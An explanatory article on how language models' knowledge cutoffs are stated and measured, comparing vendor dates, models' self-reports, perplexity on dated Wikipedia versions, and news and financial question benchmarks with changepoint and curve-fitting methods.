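# Stated knowledge cutoffs of language models and the recency of the knowledge they use

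## The several dates attached to one language model

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous collection of existing text. At some point its developer stops adding to the collection. With some exceptions, the model lacks information about what happens after that date, which is called its knowledge cutoff. For example, when Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B about factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the model applied older and laxer US thresholds and did not mention that the European Union had adopted that level as a limit in February 2024. The cutoff also matters to researchers who test whether models can forecast events, since they must pick events that the training text cannot have covered.

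A language model has several knowledge cutoff dates, which can be years apart. OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. Pęzik and colleagues at the University of Lodz collected three cutoff dates for it, as they did for most of the 34 other models they compared. They list July 2024 as OpenAI's own date, while the model gave September 2021 when they asked it. They also tested the model with questions about dated news events, and found that its answers suddenly got worse at September 2023. The answers averaged 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 2 up to that point, and 0.19 afterwards.

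The July date should be June 2024. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which the Lodz group cites as its source, gives June 2024, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page for developers gives 1 June 2024. The corrected date is still nine months later than the measured one and almost three years later than the model's own answer.

### Where a model could get a date from

Pre-training, the first and longest training stage, teaches a model to predict a large body of text. For gpt-oss-120b this body ran to trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and OpenAI gives the June 2024 cutoff in its paragraph on this data. The result, which developers call a base model, continues whatever text it receives. No label in its training text marks where the collection stopped, but the text may well include a good deal about other language models. Pęzik and colleagues list September 2021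 as OpenAI's cutoff for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, so gpt-oss-120b may be repeating what people wrote about that model. The matching dates are only weak evidence for this.

Post-training covers the later stages that turn the text predictor into an assistant. In one of these, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from example requests and answers. If some of those answers state a cutoff, the model can learn to state it too, whether or not it fits the data. Post-training can also add to what the model knows. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a published cutoff may cover only the pre-training data, while the user preference data that developers collect later adds a little information about the world after that date.

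A model can also receive a date after training, through the system prompt, which is text that the developer or operator places before the conversation. In its formatting guide for the gpt-oss models, OpenAI recommends an opening message with one line for the knowledge cutoff, June 2024, and another for the current date. A model that receives this message can copy the cutoff from it without having learned the date in training, so September 2021 is a strange reply. Pęzik and colleagues do not report how they worded the question or what system prompt, if any, they used. The cutoff line was probably missing, in which case the reply came from the weights alone, but a model can also fail to use a line in its input.

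A developer may have to tell a finished model where its knowledge ends, because the weights may not reliably supply that date. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a poster writing on the company's behalf confirms that it added a sentence with the cutoff to developers' system prompts for GPT-4o mini, a small model, without documenting the practice. According to the post, without this sentence the model "doesn't know the limit of its knowledge" and makes more mistakes about events of the past year. The post contains no measurements.

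### Six dates and who can check them

| Date | Meaning | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | The day on which the developer makes the model available | The public record |
| Vendor-stated cutoff | The date the developer publishes as the end of the model's training data or of its reliable knowledge | The published date, but seldom the data behind it |
| Self-reported cutoff | The date the model gives when asked where its own knowledge ends | The reply, which can change with the wording and the system prompt |
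| Effective cutoff | The date up to which the model's behaviour shows knowledge of a given topic or source, as estimated by a stated method | The estimate, by anyone who can put dated material to the model |
| Claim boundary | The date after which the model mostly stops saying that it knows dated facts | The model's replies about facts from successive months |
| Assumed current date | The date the model takes to be today when nothing in its input settles the matter | The model's behaviour when its input contains no date |

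The claim boundary is easily confused with the effective cutoff, because a model that declines to answer looks the same as a model that does not know. Paleka and colleagues separated the two in an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model gave its cutoff as October 2023, in line with OpenAI's documentation, and denied knowledge of anything from November 2023 onward. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it identified no particular meeting. The researchers then added a sentence to the system prompt saying that the model's cutoff was November 2023, and asked again. This time the model correctly answered that the two men had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. The added sentence had changed the model's claim boundary but not its weights. The model may not have known the date, however, because press reports in October had already discussed a November visit, and the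 researchers allow that it could have guessed the day.

gpt-oss-120b has the opposite trouble. The instruction from Pęzik and colleagues told each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" where it did not know. On questions about events after September 2023 gpt-oss-120b declined or evaded only 32.2 per cent of the time, against 5.9 per cent on earlier events, and it answered the rest, mostly wrongly. That figure is an average over about two years, so it could hide a late month from which refusals do take over. But until such a month the model goes on offering facts well past the point where it has many to offer, and this is the same model that dates the end of its knowledge to 2021. What it says about its cutoff errs on the early side and what it does with a question errs on the late side.

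A model's effective cutoff depends on the method used to estimate it. Pęzik and colleagues look for a changepoint, a date at which the average of a time-ordered series of scores shifts. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on financial facts month by month and fits a curve with a high level, a straight decline and a low level. This gives two dates, the last month of the high level and the first month of the low one. If a model's accuracy declines from March to September, its knowledge ends in March, in September or somewhere between, depending on the rule, and none of these rules is wrong. The date also depends on the kind of fact, so *FinCutBench* looks for separate boundaries for economic policy, industry news, market movements and single assets.

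The assumed current date is a different kind of date from the cutoffs. A model could state correctly when its training data ends and still get the current date wrong, because people use models for months or years after training. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b 14 months after its stated cutoff. If the model treated the last month of its data as the present, it was already more than a year behind at release.

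### Why the release date is an upper limit, and when it fails

The release date is the most reliable of the six dates, because a model with fixed weights cannot have learned about events after it came out. Paleka and colleagues therefore treat it as a strict upper bound on the model's knowledge. For forecasting tests, they consider it safer than the vendor's stated cutoff, which developers publish to warn users about unreliable answers, not to guarantee that the model knows nothing later. Anyone can check that a file of open weights has not changed, but outsiders must take the developer's word for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, so Pęzik and colleagues call the release date less reliable for those models. Some developers do promise that a model will stay the same; Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, for example, states that a model version with a date in its name does not change.

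This limit applies to the weights, however, and people usually interact with a system that includes more than the weights. The system prompt of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, reportedly included the news that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025, although the underlying model's training data ended in November 2024. Paleka and colleagues cite this as the exception to their rule, but it shows something slightly weaker. Anthropic assigns a November 2024 training date only to Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose name includes the version date 19 February 2025. If that was the model, the inauguration came after its training data ended but before its release. The operator can also change the prompt at any time after release, and the model will then appear to know of events that its weights could not contain. A search tool has the same effect. Most measurements of recency therefore use closed-book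 questions, which the model must answer without search, tools or supplied documents.

### Two kinds of vendor date

The vendor-stated cutoff can mean two different things, although it looks like the simplest of the six dates because one can look it up. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the "reliable knowledge cutoff" and July 2025 as the "training data cutoff". Anthropic defines the first as the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and the second as the broader range of the data it used. If Haiku 4.5 reported February 2025 as its cutoff, the answer would be exactly right by the first definition but five months early by the second. The two dates are six months apart for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two months apart for Claude Opus 4.1.

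Anthropic has not always kept the two dates distinct in public. In 2026 its developer documentation still listed both, giving August 2025 as the reliable date for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and January 2026 as the end of its training data. Anthropic's help page for ordinary users, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, gives only one date per model and describes it as the date up to which the model was trained. For Haiku 4.5 that date is July 2025, the end of the training data, but for Sonnet 4.6 it is August 2025, the reliable date. Readers comparing the two would think their training data ends one month apart, when the gap is six months. Anthropic has since moved to a single "Knowledge cutoff" column, which lists June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and May 2026 for Claude Opus 5, and it refers readers who want both kinds of date to a separate site, its Transparency Hub.

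Other developers give less detail. OpenAI has one line for gpt-oss-120b, which gives a date followed by the words "knowledge cutoff" and doesn't define the term. Google likewise gives a single knowledge cutoff for each of its Gemini models. Pęzik and colleagues found no published date for the models they tested from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, and they found two for AI21's Jamba Large 1.7, March 2024 and 22 August 2024, in different places. A table of vendor dates therefore mixes different kinds of dates, which is a good reason to compare a model's self-report with something measured in the same way for every model.

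### The signed gap

The signed gap is the self-reported cutoff minus the effective cutoff, in months. If the model names month *m*₁ of year *y*₁ and the measurement gives month *m*₂ of year *y*₂, then

gap = 12 × (*y*₁ − *y*₂) + (*m*₁ − *m*₂).

For gpt-oss-120b, the stated cutoff is September 2021 and the measured cutoff is September 2023, so the gap is 12 × (−2) + 0, or −24 months. The smaller gpt-oss-20b has the same stated cutoff and a measured cutoff of July 2023, so its gap is −22 months. A negative gap means that the stated cutoff is too early and the model can answer questions about the period after it. The gap for gpt-oss-120b would still be negative, at −33 months, if OpenAI's date of June 2024 replaced the measured one.

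A positive gap means that a model's stated cutoff is later than its answers support, so a user who trusts the stated cutoff will mistake outdated information for current information. The stated cutoff can still match the date the developer publishes. Llama 3.1 8B gave December 2023, the date Meta publishes, but has a gap of +9 months because Pęzik and colleagues measured its decline at March 2023.

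Every difficulty in determining the effective cutoff also affects the gap. The Lodz group found two changepoints in Claude Sonnet 4, a partial decline in February 2023 and a collapse in December 2024. The model's self-reported cutoff was April 2024. The gap is −8 months if measured from the collapse, which makes the self-reported date an understatement, but +14 months if measured from the first decline, which makes it an overstatement.

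## Recency measured from the probabilities a model gives to dated text

Researchers can also estimate a model's effective cutoff without asking it questions. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, so they can give it the same Wikipedia page as it stood in 2018, 2020 and 2022 and compare how well it predicts each version. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced this method and the term "effective cutoff" in *Dated Data*. They compared their results with the cutoff dates that developers publish, but did not ask any model for its own cutoff.

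### How the method works

The method uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ log *P*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁) ),

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to a token after reading all the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. A lower number means a better prediction.

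Cheng and colleagues built two sets of dated documents. WikiSpan contains monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. NewsSpan contains 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. They measured perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each Wikipedia page and the first 256 tokens of each *Times* article.

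They then reduced each month to one number. They dropped the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of the month's perplexities and averaged the rest, because a page that turns into a redirect for a month can have a wildly different perplexity. Finally they rescaled the monthly averages for each model so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1:

relative perplexity = (*p* − *p*min) / (*p*max − *p*min).

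The month that scores 0 is the effective cutoff. The reasoning is that training raises the probability of the text a model trains on, and raises it further when the text is repeated, so the version with the lowest perplexity should be the one whose wording is most common in the training data. The low point can be broad, and Cheng and colleagues advise treating an effective cutoff as a distribution over time.

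This reasoning does not fully apply to news, because a newspaper article normally has one version, so there are no older and newer copies to compare. Perplexity rises on articles published after the training data ends because they contain names and events that are new to the model, and the start of that rise is more informative than the month with the lowest perplexity. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), a plain-language account from the institute that built one of the tested models, describes the whole method as a search for the point where perplexity starts to rise, which fits the news test better than the Wikipedia test.

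### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a town's Wikipedia page contained the sentence "The mayor is Adams" in 2019 and "The mayor is Baker" in 2023, and that each word is one token. An invented model gives a probability of 1/2 to each of the first three words. For the fourth, it gives 1/2 to "Adams" and 1/8 to "Baker". The perplexities are

2019 version: (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2)^(−1/4) = 2.00

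2023 version: (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/8)^(−1/4) = 2.83

The model predicts the 2019 version better. The next table, whose numbers are also invented, shows the same measurement for two models over thousands of pages and six years.

| Page versions from | Model A, average perplexity | Model B, average perplexity | Relative perplexity of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12.0 | 20.4 | 0.500 |
| 2019 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
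| 2020 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 0.125 |
| 2021 | 11.0 | 20.2 | 0.250 |
| 2022 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 0.625 |
| 2023 | 14.0 | 20.8 | 1 |

Models A and B both have an effective cutoff of 2019. The rescaling never moves the lowest point, and it lets one chart show models whose raw perplexities are not comparable. But it hides how deep the low point is. Model A's perplexity is 40 per cent higher on the 2023 pages than on the 2019 pages, and Model B's is only 4 per cent higher, yet their relative curves are identical. To see how much lower a real model's perplexity is in its best year, readers need the raw values, which Cheng and colleagues have published with their code.

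### Results by model

The method gives the right answer where that answer is known and simple. Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo are early open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of 22 datasets. The Pile includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and all three models' perplexity on Wikipedia text drops noticeably around that month. Their perplexity on news articles starts to rise in early 2020, when the Pile's last web crawl ends.

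Newer models have much earlier effective cutoffs than their developers' dates suggest. For most of these models, Cheng and colleagues published curves and approximate dates. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) read the exact months off the chart. The table compares these months with the date Cheng and colleagues list for the Wikipedia copy in the training data, and with the date van Adrichem and colleagues list for the end of the training data as a whole.

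| Model | Best-predicted Wikipedia version | Wikipedia copy in the data | Months early | End of all training data | Months early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | March 2020 | March 2020 | 0 | September 2020 | 6 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | January 2020 | None | – | January or February 2023 | 36–37 |
| OLMo-7B | February or March 2020 | March 2023 | 36–37 | February or March 2023 | 36 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2019 | March 2023 | 45 | June 2023 | 48 |

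The March 2020 figure for Pythia, measured on Wikipedia text, matches the date of the Wikipedia copy in its training data. It is six months early only when compared with the end of all the training data. Van Adrichem and colleagues label their Pythia models as deduplicated, meaning trained with repeated documents removed, but Cheng and colleagues report an earlier and less sharp low point for deduplicated Pythia. The March 2020 figure therefore probably belongs to the standard version.

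The reference dates for the other models are also uncertain. Van Adrichem and colleagues give June 2023 for RedPajama and February or March for OLMo. Cheng and colleagues date the last web crawl to June 2023 for OLMo and January 2023 for RedPajama. They also date OLMo's copy of Wikipedia to March 2023 in a table but to January 2023 in a footnote. These disagreements change the gap between a model's measured date and its reference date by a few months, which matters for Pythia but not for models whose measured dates are three or four years early.

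Cheng and colleagues tested whether model size or the number of documents affected their estimates. Pythia models from 460 million to 12 billion parameters had the same low point, as did LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion. The estimates for RedPajama, LLaMA and OLMo were stable with 100 documents per month but unreliable with 50.

Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test on five newer models, all with a training cutoff of December 2023, and found even larger gaps. The low point was September or October 2018 for the two OLMo 2 models, more than five years before the cutoff. It was May 2019 for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, and November 2020 for Llama 3.2 1B. The two Llama 3.2 models are 18 months apart despite having the same stated cutoff, so the low point may not be stable across sizes in every family, as it was in the original paper. This may be because their curves are nearly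 flat, like Model B's, so small differences determine which month is lowest.

### Old pages in new crawls

The developers of several of these models had published their training data, so Cheng and colleagues could search it for the cause. They indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens and searched for each WikiSpan page, using its first 512 words as the query. They kept the ten best keyword matches and compared each with every monthly version of the page. If changing less than 20 per cent of a match's characters turned it into its closest version, they counted it as a copy from that version's month. As expected, months with many copies generally had low perplexity.

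RedPajama is the clearest case. Its training data contains a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet over 80 per cent of its Wikipedia documents are versions from before 2023. Most of these come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use. Perplexity is lowest for versions from mid-2019, around the dates of the most common versions. The search probably understates the effect, because the queries came from the model's own Wikipedia copy, which favours recent matches, and because the limit of ten matches caps the count for pages with many copies.

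However, the 80 per cent figure reflects both the age of the crawls and the old pages within each crawl. RedPajama uses five crawls from 2019 to 2023. If they were one per year and of similar size, about four-fifths of the crawled text would predate 2023 even if every crawl had contained only up-to-date pages. The figure therefore shows that old versions outnumber new ones in the training data, but not how out of date a single crawl is. Cheng and colleagues write that a 2023 crawl contains many page versions going back to 2016, but they don't give the share of the crawl that these make up.

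Falcon-RW is better evidence that old text survives on the web. Its developers excluded the wikipedia.org domain from its training data, but the model still has a low point around January 2020. Cheng and colleagues found text from Wikipedia pages in that data, copied from other websites. A website that copied a Wikipedia page in 2019 and never updated the copy will still show the 2019 text to a crawler in 2023.

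Earlier work also found that a crawl from a single month can contain pages from most of a decade. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied C4, a dataset made from the Common Crawl archive of April 2019. They took a random sample of a million web addresses and looked up when the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, had first recorded each one. They estimated that 92 per cent of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, with a long tail of pages 10 to 20 years older than the crawl. The estimate is rough because the Internet Archive had records for only about 65 per cent of the addresses, and it sometimes first records a page many months after its creation, which makes the page look newer than it is. The text at an address may also have changed since it was first recorded.

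Most pages in recent crawls come from addresses that Common Crawl has visited before. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that 0.7 billion of that crawl's 2.14 billion pages, about a third, had new addresses. Its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 479 million out of 2.10 billion, or 23 per cent. These shares are a poor guide to the age of the text, since a news site's front page has new text every day at an old address, and an old article may be copied to a new one. Still, a developer who adds the latest crawl also adds a good deal of text written before the latest month.

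### Copies that deduplication misses

Developers try to remove repeated text before training, but Cheng and colleagues found that this often fails for Wikipedia pages. The makers of C4 kept only one copy of any three-sentence passage, yet the dataset still contains two versions of the page on the actress Natalie Portman that differ only in whitespace. Falcon-RW contains two copies of a passage on the Qing dynasty that differ only in their footnote numbers. RedPajama's crawl data contains the same text about Adam Sandler ten times. Cheng and colleagues describe such duplicates as numerous but give no failure rate, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the duplicates cause.

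A model's effective cutoff depends on the ratio of new copies to old ones, so an old version that remains in the training data ten times can outweigh a current version that occurs once. Pythia shows the effect of repetition most directly because its developers trained it on both the standard Pile and a deduplicated one. The standard Pile intentionally includes its March 2020 Wikipedia copy three times. When deduplication removed the extra copies, the sharp low point at March 2020 disappeared and the model's effective cutoff moved earlier, because the older pages in the web crawls now had relatively more weight.

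Stricter deduplication would not obviously solve this problem. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, assembled training data from 114 Common Crawl archives dated May 2013 to July 2024 and considered removing pages from newer archives if older ones already contained near-identical text. By default, they instead removed duplicates only within each month, because removing them across months could delete an updated page in which only a few key facts had changed. A model needs such pages to be current.

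The value of old text also varies by source. Li and colleagues trained models on the TiC-LM archives one month at a time, with or without older months mixed in. Models trained without the older months got much worse at predicting old web pages. Including those months could worsen predictions for Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, and for the documentation of PyTorch, a software library that changes quickly. It improved predictions for mathematics questions and for the documentation of NumPy, a more stable library. The same mixture of old and new text can therefore leave a model well matched to one source but out of date for another.

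### The best-predicted version and the latest known fact

A model that predicts the 2019 version of Wikipedia best may still have knowledge of later events. In the invented example, the model gives "Baker" a probability of 1/8, far higher than it would give a name absent from its training data. It may well have learned that Baker became mayor in 2023, and it might give that answer if a question mentioned the year. The 2019 page still has the lowest perplexity because "Adams" is more common in the training data. The documentation for Cheng and colleagues' code describes the effective cutoff as the time when a model's knowledge is "most concentrated", which is more accurate than calling it the end of that knowledge.

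Experiments support this distinction. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions whose answers had changed several times since 2000. They asked Llama 2, whose training data ends in September 2022, a test set of these questions without naming a year. Its answers best matched those that were correct in 2019. They then fine-tuned the model on other questions paired with the correct answers for 2022, again without naming the year. This raised its score on the 2022 answers by up to 62 per cent relative to its original score. The training and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, and they chose training examples that the model already had some chance of getting right, so the fine-tuning is unlikely to have supplied the new answers. The model already had much of the later knowledge but did not use it by default.

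Cheng and colleagues also tested Llama 2 and found that the Wikipedia versions it predicted best were much older than its stated cutoff. The two results suggest that the perplexity method identifies the period a model defaults to when the input doesn't specify a date.

Van Adrichem and colleagues had base OLMo 2 models complete sentences such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of", covering 18 recurring events with three wordings each. The models gave the answer that was current in 2023 only 4 per cent of the time, and an older answer that had once been correct 81 per cent of the time. Ai2's warning that a model may rely on dated documents when answering factual questions is therefore reasonable, although *Dated Data* did not test any answers.

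The Lodz group's news questions give a gap of +9 months for Llama 3.1 8B. Taking the low point in perplexity, May 2019, as the effective cutoff would increase the gap to +55 months. The perplexity figure comes from the base model, but the main difference is in what the two methods measure. The question test is the better guide to whether Llama 3.1 8B has information about an event from 2022, and the +55 figure would badly mislead a user who wanted to know that.

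For the same reason, it is somewhat unfair to treat the distance from the training cutoff as an error in the perplexity method. Van Adrichem and colleagues do so when they report an average error of 2.71 years over 13 models, against 0.85 years for their own method based on verb tense. The comparison is useful to anyone who wants to know when a model's training data ends, since perplexity on Wikipedia is a poor guide to that. But Cheng and colleagues were looking for the version of a source that a model matches most closely, which can be years older than the last document in the data.

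A low point could also partly reflect wording rather than facts, because most tokens in a Wikipedia page are unrelated to recent events and editors change phrasing as well as content. TiC-LM (Li and colleagues) reduces this problem by measuring perplexity only on proper nouns and separating facts that changed between two copies of Wikipedia from those that did not. This is closer to a test of knowledge, but it still measures the probability the model assigns to a name in a given context, not whether the model would answer a question with that name.

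### Which models researchers can test this way

The calculation needs the probability of every token in a text that the researcher supplies. Anyone can compute these probabilities from open weights, but not through a commercial service that returns only the text of its answers. Explaining a result also requires being able to search the training data. Cheng and colleagues ran their test on Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, whose weights are public but whose training data is not. Gemma best predicted Wikipedia versions from roughly 2021, much later than those the other two best predicted. Cheng and colleagues put these results in an appendix as speculation, and Marone told Ai2 that the group could not verify them as it could for OLMo.

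The models are also old. None of the 13 in van Adrichem and colleagues' comparison has training data from after December 2023, and the original study's WikiSpan pages stop in April 2023. The causes may well persist in newer models, since developers can still draw on the same archives. But developers can also give recent text more weight, as the makers of the Pile did for Wikipedia. Neither study shows how much the developers of the leading commercial models have done this, and outsiders have to estimate those models' recency from answers to dated questions.

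## Recency measured from answers to dated questions, and how it varies by topic

Researchers can test how recent a commercial model's knowledge is by asking it about events from successive weeks or months and finding the point at which its answers get worse. The benchmark LLMLagBench does this with news stories and lets the model decline to answer, while FinCutBench uses financial facts and requires it to choose an answer.

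### News questions

To build LLMLagBench, Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used DeepSeek-V3-0324 to draft about 8,400 questions from them. They checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713, or about seven per week. They wanted questions that nobody could have answered before the news came out. For example, they rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, because the holiday falls on 5 May every year, but accepted one about the date Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive. The stories come from eleven British and American outlets, so the benchmark measures knowledge of English-language news. Just over half of the final questions are based on stories from *The Independent* and the *Daily Mail*.

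Each model answers all the questions, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with a reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 and 0.83). DeepSeek-V3-0324 also marks refusals in a separate pass. Under the scoring rules, a refusal should get 0, the same as a wrong answer, because it shares nothing with the reference answer.

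The scores still contain some noise. A model can correctly guess the winner of a tennis semi-final half the time, and the grader may accept a plausible mistake, such as the reply that the boxer George Foreman was still alive in 2025. Pęzik and colleagues checked one model on 252 questions from after its cutoff, and it got full marks on 20, too few to hide a large drop in scores.

### How the PELT algorithm finds a drop

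Scores on single questions jump between 0 and 2, so Pęzik and colleagues use an algorithm to find the changepoints. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011) introduced this algorithm, PELT, which is short for Pruned Exact Linear Time. It divides a time-ordered series into segments so as to minimise

total cost = (sum of the costs of all segments) + *β* × (number of changepoints).

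To find shifts in the average score, one can define a segment's cost as the sum of the squared distances between its scores and their average. Adding a changepoint never raises the total cost, so without the penalty *β* the algorithm would split the series at every point.

As an invented example, suppose that a model's average scores in six successive months are 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and that *β* is 0.5.

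| Changepoints | Sum of squared distances | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.575 | 0 | 2.575 |
| One, after month 3 | 0.040 | 0.5 | 0.540 |
| Two, after months 1 and 3 | 0.025 | 1.0 | 1.025 |

PELT finds a single changepoint, after month 3. With a penalty *β* of 3 it would find none, and with a *β* of 0.01 it would find three. The user has to choose the penalty in advance, as *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection* (2016) points out. Pęzik and colleagues do not give the penalty they used when they describe the method, so readers cannot tell how large a drop had to be to count as a changepoint.

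PELT works through the series in order and permanently discards, or prunes, any date that can no longer be the last changepoint in the best solution. This saves time and gives the same result as comparing every possible division.

### Models with one drop and models with two

The method works well on xAI's Grok-4. The model's average score was 1.67 on questions dated before 18 November 2024, the first of two changepoints identified with PELT. The second was 1 January 2025. Refusals rose from 6.5 per cent before the first changepoint to 77.0 per cent after the second. Pęzik and colleagues date the end of the model's knowledge to late 2024, and xAI gives its cutoff as November 2024.

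Claude Sonnet 4 has two drops almost two years apart. The last column of the table below is calculated by dividing the average score by the share of questions that the model answered, assuming that refusals scored 0.

| Period | Average score | Refusals | Average score when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% | 1.75 |
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% | 1.75 |
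| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% | about 1.0 |

The February 2023 drop therefore seems to come entirely from refusals. When Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about 2023 or 2024, it was as accurate as it was on earlier events. It may have known about fewer of these events, or its post-training may have made it more cautious about them. The same calculation for gpt-oss-120b gives 0.77 before its drop and 0.28 after it, so its answers became less accurate.

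Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs reflect stages of training. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, might have been pre-trained first on data up to early 2023, then given a smaller update with text up to late 2024. Their own results give a reason to doubt this. Eleven of their 35 models, from nine companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and OpenAI, have a first drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023. It is very unlikely that nine companies ended a first stage of training at the same point. More likely, the questions became harder around then, or something changed in the web text that all these companies collect. But this can't fully explain the results, because Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash show no drop until 2024.

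Refusals also make the later drops hard to interpret. GPT-4o has a single changepoint on 29 October 2023, in line with OpenAI's date, and it refused 99 per cent of questions about later events. But Paleka and colleagues changed how the same version of GPT-4o answered about November 2023 by adding one sentence to its system prompt. The measured date could therefore be the model's stated cutoff, and the model could have some knowledge of later events. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99 per cent of questions about events after June 2024, although Google gives its cutoff as January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues sensibly describe their results as the earliest probable boundaries of the training data.

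Measured recency also varies with model size. Google gives August 2024 as the cutoff for both the 27-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, but the last drop in score was in May 2024 for the larger model and January 2024 for the smaller one. The smaller model's average score was only 0.36 even before the drop. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered so few questions correctly that PELT found no changepoint.

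### Financial questions with a forced choice

FinCutBench, by Li and colleagues, avoids the problem of refusals by requiring an answer. It has 9,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, 200 for each of the 45 months from January 2023 to September 2026. Half of each month's questions are in English about the US market, and half are in Chinese about the Chinese market. One question asks on which day in August 2024 the S&P 500 share index had its lowest close. A question belongs to the month in which its answer became public, so July's inflation figure counts as an August fact. The model answers each question three times, and a model that knows nothing should get about 25 per cent right.

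A model can score much higher when it must choose an answer than when it may decline. On questions from January to September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got 53.8 per cent right when it had to choose. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know, it knew about 38 per cent of the answers. When Li and colleagues also let it answer "I don't know", it did so 96.4 per cent of the time and answered 3.5 per cent of the questions correctly. On a benchmark that scores refusals as 0, the model would appear to know almost nothing about 2026.

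Li and colleagues find a boundary in three steps, starting with the release month and the 12 months before it. If they cannot find a reliable date in this window, they extend it backwards, usually by six months at a time.

First they test for a decline. They split the window at every possible month, with at least two months on each side, and check whether accuracy in the earlier part is higher than both 25 per cent and accuracy in the later part. For a difference *d* between parts with *N*₁ and *N*₂ questions, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance is at most

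*p* = exp( −2*d*² / (1/*N*₁ + 1/*N*₂) ).

They then correct for the number of splits and windows they try, so that the chance of a false alarm for any one model is at most 5 per cent. In a 13-month window split after the seventh month, a model's overall accuracy would have to fall by about 7 percentage points to pass the test. Each of the benchmark's four topics has only a quarter of the questions, so accuracy on a single topic would have to fall by about 14 points. A model that knew little about a topic to begin with can therefore fail the test even if its knowledge ended within the window.

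The second step fits a curve to the monthly scores. Accuracy stays at a high level *H* until month *S*, falls in a straight line until month *B*, and stays at a low level *L* from then on. Between *S* and *B*,

accuracy in month *t* = *L* + (*H* − *L*) × (*B* − *t*) / (*B* − *S*).

Li and colleagues fit the curve with every permitted pair of months, *S* and *B*, and keep the pair that gives the smallest squared error. They call *B* the FinCut Boundary. They then fit the curve again with a longer minimum length for the low phase, and accept the result only if neither *S* nor *B* moves by more than one month. For Claude Haiku 5.5, *S* is October 2025 and *B* is June 2026, so accuracy on the fitted curve is halfway between its high and low levels in February 2026.

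In the third step, they draw 1,000 random samples of the questions, with replacement, and repeat the procedure on each. This shows how much the date depends on which questions are in the benchmark. For Qwen3.5-122B the boundary is December 2025, but the middle 90 per cent of the resampled dates run from February 2025 to January 2026. The boundary for a larger model from the same family is April 2025, but given this range, the eight-month difference may only reflect the choice of questions.

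FinCutBench also has a control for difficulty, which LLMLagBench lacks. Li and colleagues asked four older Qwen2.5 models the same questions. These models were released before any of the events in the comparison. Between the first four and the last four months of the window, accuracy fell by 46.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.3 points for the older models. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the drop was 10.1 points, compared with 3.9 for the older models. Harder questions therefore explain little of Sol's decline but could explain more than a third of Gemini's.

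### Measured boundaries and vendor dates

Li and colleagues compared their boundaries with the dates that developers publish.

| Model | Vendor's knowledge cutoff | Measured boundary | Middle 90 per cent of resampled dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
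| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |

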